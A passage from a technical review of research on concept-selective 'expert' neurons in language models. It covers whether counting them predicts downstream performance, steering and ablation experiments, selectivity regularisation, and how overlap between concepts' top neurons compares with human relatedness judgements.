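The other simpler predictor is the score on a single downstream test. Suau and colleagues compared expertise with the average correlation between tests, but someone choosing a model could use one informative test instead. With their list of scores, we can correlate each GLUE task with the average of the other eight, so that no task helps to predict itself. The r² is 0.997 for RTE, 0.98 for QNLI, 0.92 for SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), 0.88 for MNLI, 0.85 for CoLA (grammatical acceptability) and 0.71 for WNLI. Expertise has an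 r² of 0.90 with the average of the eight tasks other than RTE.

Fine-tuning a model like BERT-B on RTE takes minutes because RTE has only about 2,500 training examples. Running the model over all the concept sentences takes about six hours on one processor, so on these timings there would be little reason to count expert units.

Choosing RTE after seeing the results repeats the mistake made in choosing γ*. RoBERTa-L also received special treatment on both RTE and QNLI, which raised its scores on the tasks that now look most predictive. Results on a dataset as small as RTE also vary between fine-tuning runs, so one would need several runs. So one well-chosen test probably predicts the rest about as well as expertise does, and it doesn't require a collection of labelled concepts.

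### Predictors the 2020 study left out

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is an obvious simpler predictor to test. Computing it takes one pass over unseen text and no labels. Losses were hard to compare across the ten models of 2020, because BERT and RoBERTa fill in hidden words while GPT-2 predicts the next one, and because models with different vocabularies divide text into different tokens. The Pythia models all predict the next token and share a vocabulary, so their losses can be compared.

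The quantisation hypothesis could explain a correlation between loss and expert counts. If models learn features in order of how much each one lowers the loss, then a model with lower loss has learned more features, and some of those will have their own units. Counting experts would then be an indirect way of measuring the loss. The count would be worth computing only if it predicted which of two models with equal loss performs better.

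Other methods rank models by statistics of their weight matrices, which requires no text, or by transferability scores. A transferability score uses labelled examples from the target task to estimate, without fine-tuning, how well the model's existing features separate the labels. Using the target task is in principle an advantage over using a fixed list of nouns, because a model might lack an expert for "elevator" and still be excellent at judging grammar. The 2020 study does not compare expertise with either kind of method.

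One can also count the neurons a model uses instead of the concepts it detects. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) takes its definition of an activated neuron from work by Cao and colleagues on what they call the model utility law. For a given question and answer, a neuron counts as activated if its contribution to at least one token of the answer exceeds a threshold η. This definition requires no labelled concepts, and a neuron can meet it regardless of how selective it is.

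A large set is harder to interpret. More expert units are supposed to indicate a better model, but a capable model might need fewer neurons than a weak one for an easy question. A model that gives long answers would also appear to use more of its neurons, because each further token can add neurons to the set and none can remove them. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* builds the sets for individual answers and looks for activation patterns that go with good performance. The sets are therefore more natural for comparing answers than for ranking pretrained models, where differences in answer length and total number of neurons would both affect the count.

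## Do selective neurons produce good performance or only accompany it?

Even a perfect correlation between expert units and downstream scores would not show whether a trained model uses those units when it writes, or whether they only become active alongside the mechanism that produces the text. Nor would it show whether learning selective units made the network perform better. A model could depend heavily on its expert units and still have done just as well if training had given it less selective ones. Answering the first question requires interventions on a trained model, while the second requires changes to training.

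### Forcing the top units

Suau and colleagues use steering to test whether GPT-2 relies on its expert units. They force the top k units for a concept to fixed values. The 2020 paper uses each unit's median response to sentences that contain the concept, and the 2022 paper uses the mean. Because the experimenter sets the values, any change in the text must come from those units rather than from something correlated with them.

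The reasoning behind the experiment splits the probability of a text x that contains concept c into two factors:

p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) × p(x).

The factor p(x) keeps the text fluent, and p(c | x) pulls it towards the concept. Suau and colleagues hypothesise that expert units already supply the second factor inside the model. Forcing more of them should then produce more of the concept, until the text stops making sense. GPT2-L's continuations of "Once upon a time" for the concept "bird" roughly follow this pattern:

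| Units forced | Share of 414,720 units | What the model wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | A friend who used to teach high school English |
| 40 | 0.010% | Valuable treasures, then a horse |
| 60 | 0.014% | An invasion of house sparrows |
| 80 | 0.019% | Ancestors riding on "chicken-like air wings" |
| 200 | 0.048% | Birds chasing each other, then "bird" over and over |

The number of units is strikingly small. But the table illustrates the effect more than it measures it, because it shows single examples and the model chooses words partly at random. Another continuation with 40 units might well have mentioned a sparrow.

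The 2022 paper has better evidence, from GPT2-M. Suau and colleagues forced the top 30 units for "man" after "The nurse said that", and the top 30 for "woman" after "The doctor said that", then estimated how often the model continued with "he" or "she". They repeated this with successive sets of 30 units further down the ranking, and with ten random sets of 30. The top 30 had the largest effect, and lower-ranked sets tended to have less, though units ranked 121 to 150 in one test and 91 to 120 in the other had more effect than the trend would predict. The researchers suggest that the ranking misses some good units, or that units work jointly and shouldn't be ranked separately.

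They also measured how many units it took to make "he" and "she" equally likely in 1,037 contexts that mention an occupation. The median was about 15 units for "woman" and 4 for "man", out of 221,184. Occupations with a stronger initial bias needed more units, with correlations of about 0.8 in absolute value for "woman" and 0.65 for "man". A graded relation like this is hard to get by chance. The result also goes a little beyond word detection, since the concept was "man" and the outcome was "he", although sentences about a man often contain "he" too.

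However, forcing puts the model in a state that ordinary text about birds would not produce. A unit's response to a sentence is its maximum over the tokens, so forcing holds the unit at its typical peak on every token. A "bird" unit might normally reach that level on only one word in twenty. The experiment shows that later layers respond to these units, but not how much the units contribute without forcing.

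### Adding a concept is easier than removing it

If a model relied only on expert units for a concept, setting them to zero should remove the concept. Suau and colleagues reported in 2022 that it did not, but gave no figures. Similarly, the sentiment neuron could control the tone of generated reviews, but *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that ablating it had equivocal effects on performance in a 2019 study by Donnelly and Roegiest.

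Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, measured the effect of removal, using toxic language as the concept. They scored units by AUROC instead of AP on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. They then intervened on the selected units and scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of 5,000 prompts.

| Model | Toxicity, unmodified | Top units set to zero | Units damped by AUROC |
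|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 |
| Llama-v2 (7B) | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 |

So the 2022 finding roughly holds for five of the models and fails for the other two, where zeroing cut toxicity by factors of 2.9 and 3.7. Zeroing did little damage to Mistral. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text (higher means worse prediction) rose from 6.24 to 6.78, and its score on common-sense tests hardly changed. Llama's perplexity rose more, from 5.98 to 7.92. Llama and Mistral both use gated MLPs, in which a second set of values multiplies the activations, and the other five models don't. Gating might explain why the finding fails for these two, but the models also differ in training data and many other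 ways.

Damping, a gentler intervention, multiplies the output of every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 by 2 × (1 − AUROC), so a unit at 0.9 keeps a fifth of its activation and one just above 0.5 keeps nearly all of it. About half of the units unrelated to toxicity will be slightly above 0.5 by chance, so the method must damp a very large number of units, most of them lightly. Damping worked better than zeroing in the five models where zeroing had little effect, which suggests that toxicity in those models depends on many weakly selective units.

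In MPT-7B, zeroing more than 2,000 units damaged the model's predictions and made its text more toxic. Halving the activations instead let the researchers intervene on up to about 4,000 units, and with the best settings toxicity fell by a factor of 2.3 while perplexity rose by 0.92. When they damped random sets of units, perplexity got worse and toxicity barely changed. The selected units are clearly involved in toxic output, even where zeroing them isn't enough to stop it.

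Redundancy is the most natural explanation for why inducing a concept is easier than removing it. Suppose 500 units respond to birds, and any 50 of them are enough to make the model write about birds. Activating the top 50 then induces the concept, but zeroing them doesn't remove it because the other 450 remain, so the top 50 are sufficient but not necessary. There may also be a technical reason. A unit's usual value in text without the concept need not be zero, so zeroing it doesn't always signal that the concept is absent.

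Redundancy raises a doubt about the 2020 claim on performance. If hundreds of units carry the same concept, it is not obvious why a model should perform better when its best unit has an AP of 0.998, high enough for the concept to count as acquired, than when that unit has an AP of 0.98, which is too low.

### Moving a readout without moving the output

Harada and Hamada found a different gap when they intervened on the top 30 percent of Llama 3's MLP units for a personality trait. To boost a trait, they set its units to the 99th percentile of their activations on questionnaire items about that trait. To suppress it, they set them to the 1st percentile of their activations on other items. They then looked at both the trait that a linear probe read from the model's internal state and the trait that the model named.

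Combining boosting and suppression at layer 16 switched the probe's prediction to the intended trait in more than 80 percent of cases for some traits. Suppression alone was again less precise, mostly spreading the predictions across the other traits. The model's own answers changed much less, by up to about 50 percent, and often to the wrong trait. For agreeableness and negative emotionality, many answers changed to extraversion instead. When the researchers intervened on layer 16 alone, the model's answer almost never changed as intended.

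The success with the probe is unsurprising, because the probe reads the residual stream at the layer where the researchers intervened. They intervened on 30 percent of that layer's MLP units, which is about 4,300 neurons writing directly into that stream. The weaker result for the model's own answers is better evidence of what the model uses. Even there, the intervention covered 30 percent of all units, far more than the handful of expert units in the 2020 study.

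### Neurons chosen for their effect

Arora and colleagues instead choose neurons by their effect on the output, regardless of what they are selective for. For example, in a sentence that begins "The parents", the next word should be "are" and not "is". For each neuron, the researchers take the difference between its activations for "The parents" and "The parent", and multiply it by an estimate of how strongly the neuron influences the choice of verb. They keep the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average values. If the model still ranks "are" above "is", the selected set is sufficient. Then they do the reverse and set only the selected neurons to their average values. If the model no longer ranks "are" above "is", the set is also necessary.

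In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. So a small set of neurons can be necessary, at least when researchers choose the neurons by their effect. But the task is much narrower than writing about birds, because its sentences follow four templates. The researchers also select neurons separately at each position in the sentence, so the same neuron can matter at one word and not at another.

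They also traced questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question they found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, rescaling the activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Rescaling just one neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 questions of this kind.

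This is the best evidence so far that a single neuron with an intelligible role can have a large effect. It does not show that selective neurons usually do, because the neurons were chosen for their influence and interpreted only afterwards. Ranking the same neurons by AP and by effect, then measuring how well the two rankings agree, would connect this result with the 2020 study.

### An audit of 17 models

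Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, come closer to testing the best single unit. They studied 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. When they held the most concept-selective MLP neuron at a fixed value, the text got worse but the concept did not appear. Adding a direction to the residual stream did make the concept appear. To find the direction for Paris, they averaged the model's internal states over sentences about Paris and subtracted the average over neutral sentences. Adding this direction steered a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower, and the text stayed fluent.

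That is a problem for a measure that depends entirely on the best unit for each concept. The best neurons also looked less selective on new sentences. In one representative model, the gap between a neuron's average activations with and without the concept fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2. For several concepts, the neuron did worse than expected for an arbitrary made-up concept. However, the audit used only roughly three to eight sentences for each steering direction. OneSec has at least 100 positive examples per concept, so luck should inflate the 2020 scores much less.

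The audit also shows how much the results depend on how researchers pick neurons. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, removed them, and measured how much worse the model predicted each language. When they ranked neurons by estimated effect on the predictions, removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. In nine of the models, they also ranked neurons by how strongly they fired for each language. With this ranking, removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more in seven models, and removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more in seven. AP also ranks units by how they fire, not by their effect on the predictions.

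Comparisons between models are also difficult because the same intervention can be stronger in one model than in another. In five Qwen3 models, the effect of steering seemed to grow steadily with model size when the researchers applied a push of fixed strength. After they scaled the push to each model's own activations and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, steering still worked at every size, but its effect no longer showed a significant trend. The confidence interval still allows a moderate rise. Forcing has the same problem. Forcing forty units is not an equally strong intervention in GPT2-M and GPT2-L, so one can't compare how much two models rely on their experts by counting the units it takes to steer them.

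Together, these results suggest that models use many of their selective units, in groups and alongside many other units. There is little evidence that a model depends on its single best unit for a typical concept.

### Does selectivity help a network learn?

Interventions on a trained model can't show whether it needed selective units to learn to perform well. A network may depend on a unit because it was trained with that unit, and might have performed equally well had it never learned it. The main experiments on this question use image classifiers and measure accuracy on unseen images from the same dataset, not downstream performance.

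Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how quickly accuracy fell as they set more and more units to zero. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. They then trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), using 96 combinations of training settings. Networks that better tolerated the loss of units tended to have higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.914.

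Like the 2020 result, this is a correlation, but it covers 192 networks instead of five, and the networks that depended less on any single unit tended to do better. Dependence on a unit is not the same as selectivity, so Morcos and colleagues also checked whether removing the more selective units did more damage. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. They also found that batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, made units less selective for single classes and made networks more robust to losing units.

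Leavitt and Morcos went further and changed selectivity directly. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

SI = (a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and b is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has an SI of 0.5. A unit that responds only to dogs has an SI of 1. The researchers then trained networks to minimise

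loss = classification error − α × mean SI.

Training rewards selective units when α is positive and penalises them when α is negative. Twenty copies of each network were trained at each value of α.

When ResNet18 was trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, its mean selectivity was 0.35 and its test accuracy was 51.57 percent. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 percent. Accuracy did not drop back to its original level until selectivity had fallen to 0.12. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the researchers cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 percentage points.

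Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. In ResNet18, even the smallest positive α significantly lowered accuracy, and at α = 5 it had fallen to about 25 percent. The networks seem to learn about as much selectivity as they can have without losing accuracy, and sometimes more.

The penalty made the representation less selective in most of the network. It could instead have only rotated the representation so that each class lay along a mixture of units, as in the rotation experiment in *Network Dissection*. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the mixtures of units with the highest possible selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed.

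The experiment shows that these networks did not need most of the selectivity they normally learn. It is still hard to say that lower selectivity itself caused the better accuracy, because the extra term changes the whole course of training, and many kinds of mild constraint improve test accuracy by discouraging memorisation.

### The choice of concepts can reverse the sign

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described each neuron in an image classifier and a language model by a logical formula, such as "water or river, but not blue", and scored how well the formula matched the inputs that activate the neuron. They then measured each model's accuracy on those inputs. The image classifier was more accurate when neurons with better-matching formulas were active (r = 0.31), but the language model was less accurate (r = −0.60).

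The language model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The neurons that were easiest to explain often followed crude rules. One fired when the second sentence contained words such as "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping", and pushed the model towards "contradiction". Such rules work on many examples in the training data but fail on harder examples. The formulas used mostly single words and parts of speech, so a neuron that fitted one well was unlikely to be comparing the meanings of two sentences. Mu and Andreas conclude that the relation between interpretability and performance depends on which concepts one looks for.

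That is a useful warning about a list of 1,641 nouns, but it comes from a recurrent network trained only to compare sentences, a task in which reacting to "sleeping" is a shortcut. A pretrained model has to predict words of every kind, and recognising "elevator" is a legitimate part of doing that. A noun detector could therefore be harmless or helpful in pretraining, even if a similar neuron is a bad sign in the sentence-comparison network.

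### Do the image results apply to pretrained transformers?

There are good reasons to expect something similar in transformers. Superposition lets several features share capacity that a dedicated unit would reserve for one, and RoBERTa-B's lead over BERT-B shows that a model can improve a lot without gaining many expert units.

But there are good reasons to doubt that this applies to language models, and Leavitt and Morcos limit their conclusions to convolutional networks that classify images. In those networks, the class is the answer the network must give, so a middle-layer unit that responds to only one class in effect commits to an answer before later layers have processed the image. In a language model, a concept like "chair" is part of the evidence used to predict something else, and identifying it early does no obvious harm.

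The two measures of selectivity can also disagree sharply. If a unit's activation is 1.1 on every dog image and 1.0 on every other image, its class selectivity is only 0.05, but its AP is 1 because all the dog images rank first. If another unit activates only on a tenth of the dog images, its class selectivity is 1, but its activation doesn't distinguish the remaining dog images from images of other classes. When one image in ten shows a dog, that unit's AP is only about 0.22. A penalty on class selectivity might therefore leave the number of expert units unchanged, or even raise it.

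Leavitt and Morcos changed the mean selectivity of all units, while concept expertise depends on the single best unit for each concept. A network with low mean selectivity could still contain a few thousand excellent detectors.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same inputs in independently trained transformers. Two neurons count as a pair if each is the other's closest match in the other model. Across language models of up to 30 billion parameters from four families, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall by almost 80 percent. The Rosetta neurons became more selective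 as models grew, while the other neurons stayed less selective. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for neurons. A dedicated neuron is worthwhile only for the features that reduce the loss the most. A larger network can dedicate neurons to more features, while an even larger number of minor features share neurons.

If that is right, larger models would have more excellent single units and perform better because they have more room, without the units causing the performance. The units could still have a weaker causal role, since a clean signal for an important feature may well be easier for later layers to use. On the present evidence, the common cause seems the more likely explanation for most of the 2020 correlation. Model size can't explain the gap between BERT-L and RoBERTa-L, but the difference in training could be the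 common cause there.

### Changing selectivity during training

A direct test would change selectivity while a transformer is learning. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses a similar method, changing how networks learn to influence which of several possible solutions they reach. In small networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock), changing one setting cut the number of nearly unused units from 81 to none, while test accuracy fell from 99.3 to 97.4 percent. With layer normalisation, which most transformers use, the same change only reduced the number from 164 to 161. The researchers also trained a GPT-2-style model with about 30 million parameters on short stories, to test what determines which MLP units stay in use. But a unit can stay in use without being selective for a concept.

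One could test this with a slightly modified version of Leavitt and Morcos's regulariser. Several copies of a small language model would train on the same text, with concepts replacing the image classes in the selectivity term, so that units become more selective in some copies and less selective in others. AP is unsuitable as a training target because it changes in jumps, but one could measure it afterwards to check that the number of expert units had changed. Each copy would then get the same fine-tuning on the same tasks. If expert units help, the copies with more of them should score higher even when all the copies predict text equally well. If the common-cause explanation is right, they should score the same or lower.

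## What does overlap between two concepts' top neurons show?

Superposition and redundancy both imply that concepts share units. In RoBERTa-L, "chair" and "table" share well over half of their top units, and Suau and colleagues took overlaps like this as evidence that the model had learned related concepts together. But a unit might rank highly for two concepts only because it responds to words that tend to appear in sentences about either, rather than to anything their meanings share.

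### Calculating the overlap

For each concept, Suau and colleagues rank all of a model's units by average precision (AP) and keep those above the 99th percentile. If S(q) and S(v) are the resulting lists for concepts q and v, their overlap is

Ω(q, v) = |S(q) ∩ S(v)| / |S(q) ∪ S(v)|.

The top of the fraction counts the units on both lists, and the bottom counts the units on at least one. Ω is 0 if the lists share no units and 1 if they are identical.

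RoBERTa-L has 221,184 units, so each list has about 2,212. If two lists share n units, then 2 × 2,212 − n = 4,424 − n units are on at least one of them. For "chair" in the sense of a seat and "table" in the sense of furniture, Ω is 0.458, so

n = 0.458 × 4,424 / 1.458 ≈ 1,390.

About 63 percent of the units on each list are therefore also on the other. Ω is lower because its denominator includes the unshared units from both lists.

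If the two lists were independent, 1 percent of the units on one list would also be on the other. That is about 22 units, which gives an Ω of 22 / 4,402 = 0.005. The overlap between "chair" and "table" is about 90 times as large.

### What unrelated concepts would share

Independence is too weak a baseline, because some units separate many different sets of sentences well. A unit that responds to descriptions of physical objects could rank highly for "chair", "truck" and "elevator". A unit whose maximum activation rises with sentence length could rank highly for every concept whose positive sentences happen to be long.

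A modest number of such general-purpose units would raise Ω substantially. If they filled half of every list, any two concepts would share at least 1,106 units, and Ω would be at least 1,106 / 3,318 = 0.333. The kind of layer the top units come from affects Ω much less. If they all came from the B layers, which have four ninths of the units, two otherwise independent lists would share about 50 units instead of 22, and Ω would be only 0.011.

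A better baseline is the mean overlap between many pairs of unrelated concepts in the same model, since that includes whatever the general-purpose units contribute. Suau and colleagues don't report this mean, but they list the five closest concepts for each of a few examples, which limits how large the background overlap can be for those examples. For "market" in the sense of a product's customers, the fifth-closest concept has an Ω of 0.198, so none of the more than 1,600 remaining concepts can exceed that. Units that are among the top neurons for every concept can therefore make up at most a third of the top neurons for "market".

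The background might be much higher for other concepts. The fifth-closest concept to "suspension" (a temporary stop) is "attempt", with an Ω of 0.380. Two senses of "market" have a lower Ω, 0.353, although they are much more closely related. Comparing the neighbours of one concept is therefore safer than comparing Ω values across concepts, at least until someone subtracts each concept's average.

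Polysemantic neurons are another reason to be careful about interpreting overlap. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) inspected 50 randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. A neuron like that could appear on two concepts' lists for different reasons.

Differences in overlap are therefore more informative than the level of overlap. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies this reasoning to grammar. For each of several sentence structures, it selects the 5 percent of neurons in each layer that most influence whether a verb agrees with its subject. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, the overlap was higher between structures that people would consider more alike. If the same neurons handled agreement in every structure, the overlap would be high and about equal for all pairs. These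 neurons were chosen for their effect on the output, so the link between overlap and similarity isn't limited to neurons that classify well.

### Two chairs and two markets

The best examples in the 2020 study are words with more than one sense. These are the closest concepts in RoBERTa-L, where "against" separates the positive sense of a homograph concept from the negative one:

| Concept | Closest concepts, with Ω |
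|---|---|
| Chair (seat) | table (furniture) 0.458; bed 0.361; cup 0.341; table (furniture) against table (data) 0.336; floor 0.328 |
| Chair (professorship) | chair (professorship) against chair (seat) 0.575; fellow 0.371; director 0.297; administration 0.243; member 0.241 |
| Market (commercial activity) | economy 0.388; market (customers) 0.353; capital 0.349; labour 0.304; wealth 0.267 |
| Market (customers) | market (commercial activity) 0.353; industry 0.221; banking 0.211; market (customers) against market (commercial activity) 0.208; leader 0.198 |

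The "seat" sense of "chair" shares top neurons with other household objects, and the "professorship" sense shares them with roles in institutions. Suau and colleagues conclude that the model takes meaning into account, and the table supports this conclusion better than the AP scores of single units do.

The seat sense of "chair" isn't among the five concepts closest to the professorship sense, so the overlap between the two is at most 0.241. That means they share at most about 860 of their top 2,212 units, or 39 percent. A unit that detects only the word "chair" should rank highly for both senses, because the random negatives seldom contain the word. Most of the top units for each sense must therefore be responding to something else in the sentences, though the single best one may well be a word detector.

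The two senses of "market" do appear near each other. Their overlap is 0.353, which means they share about 1,150 units, or 52 percent of each list. Suau and colleagues present this as a case of two similar meanings, which is reasonable. OneSec's automatic labels might also have mixed up the two senses. But if the labels were arbitrary, both sets of positive examples would be samples from the same pool, and the overlap would probably be closer to the 0.8 that repeated sampling gave for single concepts in GPT-2. This comparison is rough because that experiment selected units by a threshold instead of taking the top 1 percent.

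### Overlap that comes from the sentences

The highest value in the table, 0.575, is partly due to how the concepts were constructed. The professorship concept and the homograph concept both use sentences about professorships as positives and differ only in their negatives, so a unit that responds to talk of universities will rank those sentences near the top in both tests. The size of this effect varies, since the same construction gives only 0.208 for "market", where no unit separates the two senses well.

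The overlap of 0.336 between "chair" and the homograph concept for "table", which separates furniture from tables of data, is much better evidence. These two concepts have different positives, and the word "table" is in both the positives and the negatives of the homograph concept, so a detector for the word can't tell them apart. Yet about half of the homograph concept's top units are also top units for "chair". They probably respond to context, such as rooms, meals or wood. Similarly, "phone" in the sense of a speech sound has an overlap of 0.335 with the concept that separates American English from American people.

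Overlap could also reflect which words occur together, which isn't quite the same as similarity of meaning. Chairs and tables often occur in the same sentence, and a unit's score for a sentence is its maximum over all the tokens. Suppose "table" appears in 15 percent of 1,000 sentences about chairs and in 1 percent of 1,000 negatives. A unit that detects "table" and otherwise ranks sentences at random would have an AP of about 0.62 for "chair", against a base rate of 0.5. If all the other units ranked sentences at random, this would put it in the top 1 percent, which would start at about 0.53. The real cut-off is probably higher, but Suau and colleagues don't give it. For a typical concept, nearly all of the 2,212 units in the top 1 percent have an AP below 0.95, so many of them could be mediocre detectors.

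*SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) distinguishes similarity from association. A car is similar to a bike, because both have wheels and carry people. It is associated with petrol, but not similar to it, because the two often occur together. The neighbours of "chair" include both a similar concept, "bed", which is also a piece of furniture, and an associated one, "cup", which has little in common with a chair except that both are found in kitchens. The paper also reports broad agreement in earlier work that models using a wider window of text tend to capture association better, while narrower windows favour similarity. The expert search uses whole sentences, so one would expect it to lean towards association.

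Some concepts' neighbours match their example sentences better than their dictionary definitions. WordNet defines the "fellow" that overlaps with a professorship as a friend who is often in someone's company, and the "leader" that overlaps with "market" as an article sold at a loss to attract customers. Many of the sentences with these labels are probably about fellows of a college and market leaders. Suau and colleagues suggest using overlap to explain a concept whose definition is unknown, for example when a dialogue system fails. That could work well if the neighbours are taken to explain the sentences and not the label. Overlap might also be a good way to find wrong labels.

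The 2020 study doesn't control for how similar the sentences themselves are. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does, for a related question. It reports that 46 tasks fell into four groups according to which neurons they shared. To test whether similar prompts might explain this, the researchers replaced neuron overlap with prompt similarity, measured in four ways. One compared how often the prompts used distinctive words, and another used a separate model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. The paper concludes that prompt similarity doesn't drive the grouping.

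The same check would be easy to run on OneSec. If the vocabulary of the sentences predicted Ω almost perfectly, the overlap would reveal little about the model. But if "chair" and "table" shared more units than the vocabulary of their sentences predicts, the extra overlap would have to come from the model.

### Agreement with human judgements

Fedzechkina and colleagues tested overlap on many more pairs, in the same three Pythia models they used to study expert counts. They took 1,000 word pairs from MEN, a dataset of 3,000 pairs that people have rated for relatedness. For each pair, they compared the Jaccard similarity of the two expert sets with the human rating.

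At an AP threshold of 0.5, the rank correlations in the fully trained models were 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79, from the smallest model to the largest. Correlations this high show that the orderly neighbours in the 2020 study weren't just a few well-chosen examples.

This measure differs a little from Ω because it uses a fixed threshold, so the expert sets can have very different sizes. If one concept has 100 experts and another has 1,000, their similarity can't exceed 0.1, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. Taking the top 1 percent avoids this problem but includes weak units when a concept has few good ones.

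The threshold of 0.5 is well above this study's base rate of about 0.29. That makes the correlations more convincing, because fewer units can be in the expert sets by luck. Comparing all the raw AP values gave similar correlations to comparing the sets at 0.5, and the researchers concluded that what matters most is whether a unit is positively or negatively associated with the concept. The high threshold undermines that interpretation, because a cut at 0.5 doesn't separate those two groups.

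The paper gives the agreement between humans as 0.84, which would put the largest model close to human level. Bruni, Tran and Baroni, who created MEN, explain this figure on its web page. A pair's MEN score is the number of times, out of 50, that a rater judged it more related than another pair. Each rater saw different comparisons, so ordinary agreement between raters can't be computed. Two of the creators therefore rated all 3,000 pairs themselves. Their averaged ratings correlated at 0.84 with the MEN scores, but their individual ratings correlated at only 0.68 with each other. So 0.84 measures how well the average of two experts matches a crowd, which is a higher standard than agreement between two people.

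For MEN, Bruni and colleagues asked raters only about relatedness and didn't explain how it differs from similarity. Their examples of related words included both "car"/"automobile" and "wheels"/"car". Hill and colleagues criticise the result, which is that MEN gives high ratings to associated words such as "coffee" and "cup". If shared units reflect words that occur together, we would expect overlap to agree well with MEN. Hill and colleagues created SimLex-999 to separate the two relations. They asked people to rate similarity and included many pairs, such as "movie" and "theater", that are strongly associated but not similar. Running the expert search on those pairs would show which relation the overlap follows.

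### Is the comparison with word embeddings fair?

Fedzechkina and colleagues also report that expert overlap matches human ratings far better than word embeddings do. They gave Pythia one word at a time, used its final-layer activations as the word's embedding, and measured the similarity of two words by the angle between their embeddings. The correlation between these similarities and the human ratings never exceeded 0.25.

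This is a weak baseline. The final layer prepares the prediction of the next token, so it may represent what tends to follow "cup" more than what a cup is. The expert search also uses 400 sentences for each concept, written by a model whose prompt included the WordNet definition, while the embedding comes from a single word without context.

Much older word embeddings do about as well as the experts. ACL's *MEN Test Collection (State of the art)* lists results on the 1,000 test pairs:

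| Method | Rank correlation with MEN |
|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, final-layer embeddings of single words | at most 0.25 |
| Pythia-70M, expert overlap | 0.70 |
| Pythia-12B, expert overlap | 0.79 |
| GloVe | 0.798 |
| LexVec | 0.813 |
| Best hybrid method | 0.867 |

GloVe, from 2014, uses no transformer. It gives each word one fixed list of numbers, based on which words occur near it in a large collection of text, so it doesn't separate a word's senses. Fedzechkina and colleagues had expected expert sets to do better than embeddings because expert sets can distinguish senses, but GloVe's score suggests that a method can do well on MEN without this ability. Hybrid methods use more than text, and three of the four on the list exceed the supposed human ceiling of 0.84.

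The experts' correlation of 0.79 still stands, but fairly simple statistics about which words occur together can also match MEN. In the journal version, *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina adds sentence embeddings and sparse autoencoder features to the comparison and reports that expert overlap beats both. Sentence embeddings are a fairer comparison because they also use context. An even closer comparison would average the model's internal states over the same 400 sentences, in the layers that contain the experts.

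### Do shared units form a hierarchy?

If a model represents dogs as a kind of animal, then the units that respond to all sorts of animals should also respond to "animal". Fedzechkina and colleagues tested this with ten categories of four members each. Let E(c) be the set of experts for concept c at a threshold of 0.5. They first find the experts that all four members share:

M = E(dog) ∩ E(cat) ∩ E(horse) ∩ E(cheetah).

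They then calculate the percentage of these that are also experts for the category:

100 × |E(animal) ∩ M| / |M|.

They compared the result with two baselines. In the first, they gave each category random members, so that "animal" might get "jacket", "liver", "doctor" and "red". In the second, they kept the groups together but assigned them to random categories, so that "animal" might get "sock", "shirt", "jeans" and "jacket". These are some of the results for Pythia-12B:

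| Category | Real members | Random members | Group from a random category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 42.46% | 0.58% | 8.31% |
| Occupation | 32.31% | 2.56% | 5.68% |
| Furniture | 69.98% | 9.20% | 5.48% |
| Vehicle | 73.61% | 6.12% | 14.61% |
| Sport | 75.76% | 9.24% | 12.67% |

The averages over all ten categories are 58 percent for the real members, 6 percent for random members and 8 percent for groups from a random category. The shuffling sometimes produced correct pairings by chance, so the true baselines are probably lower.

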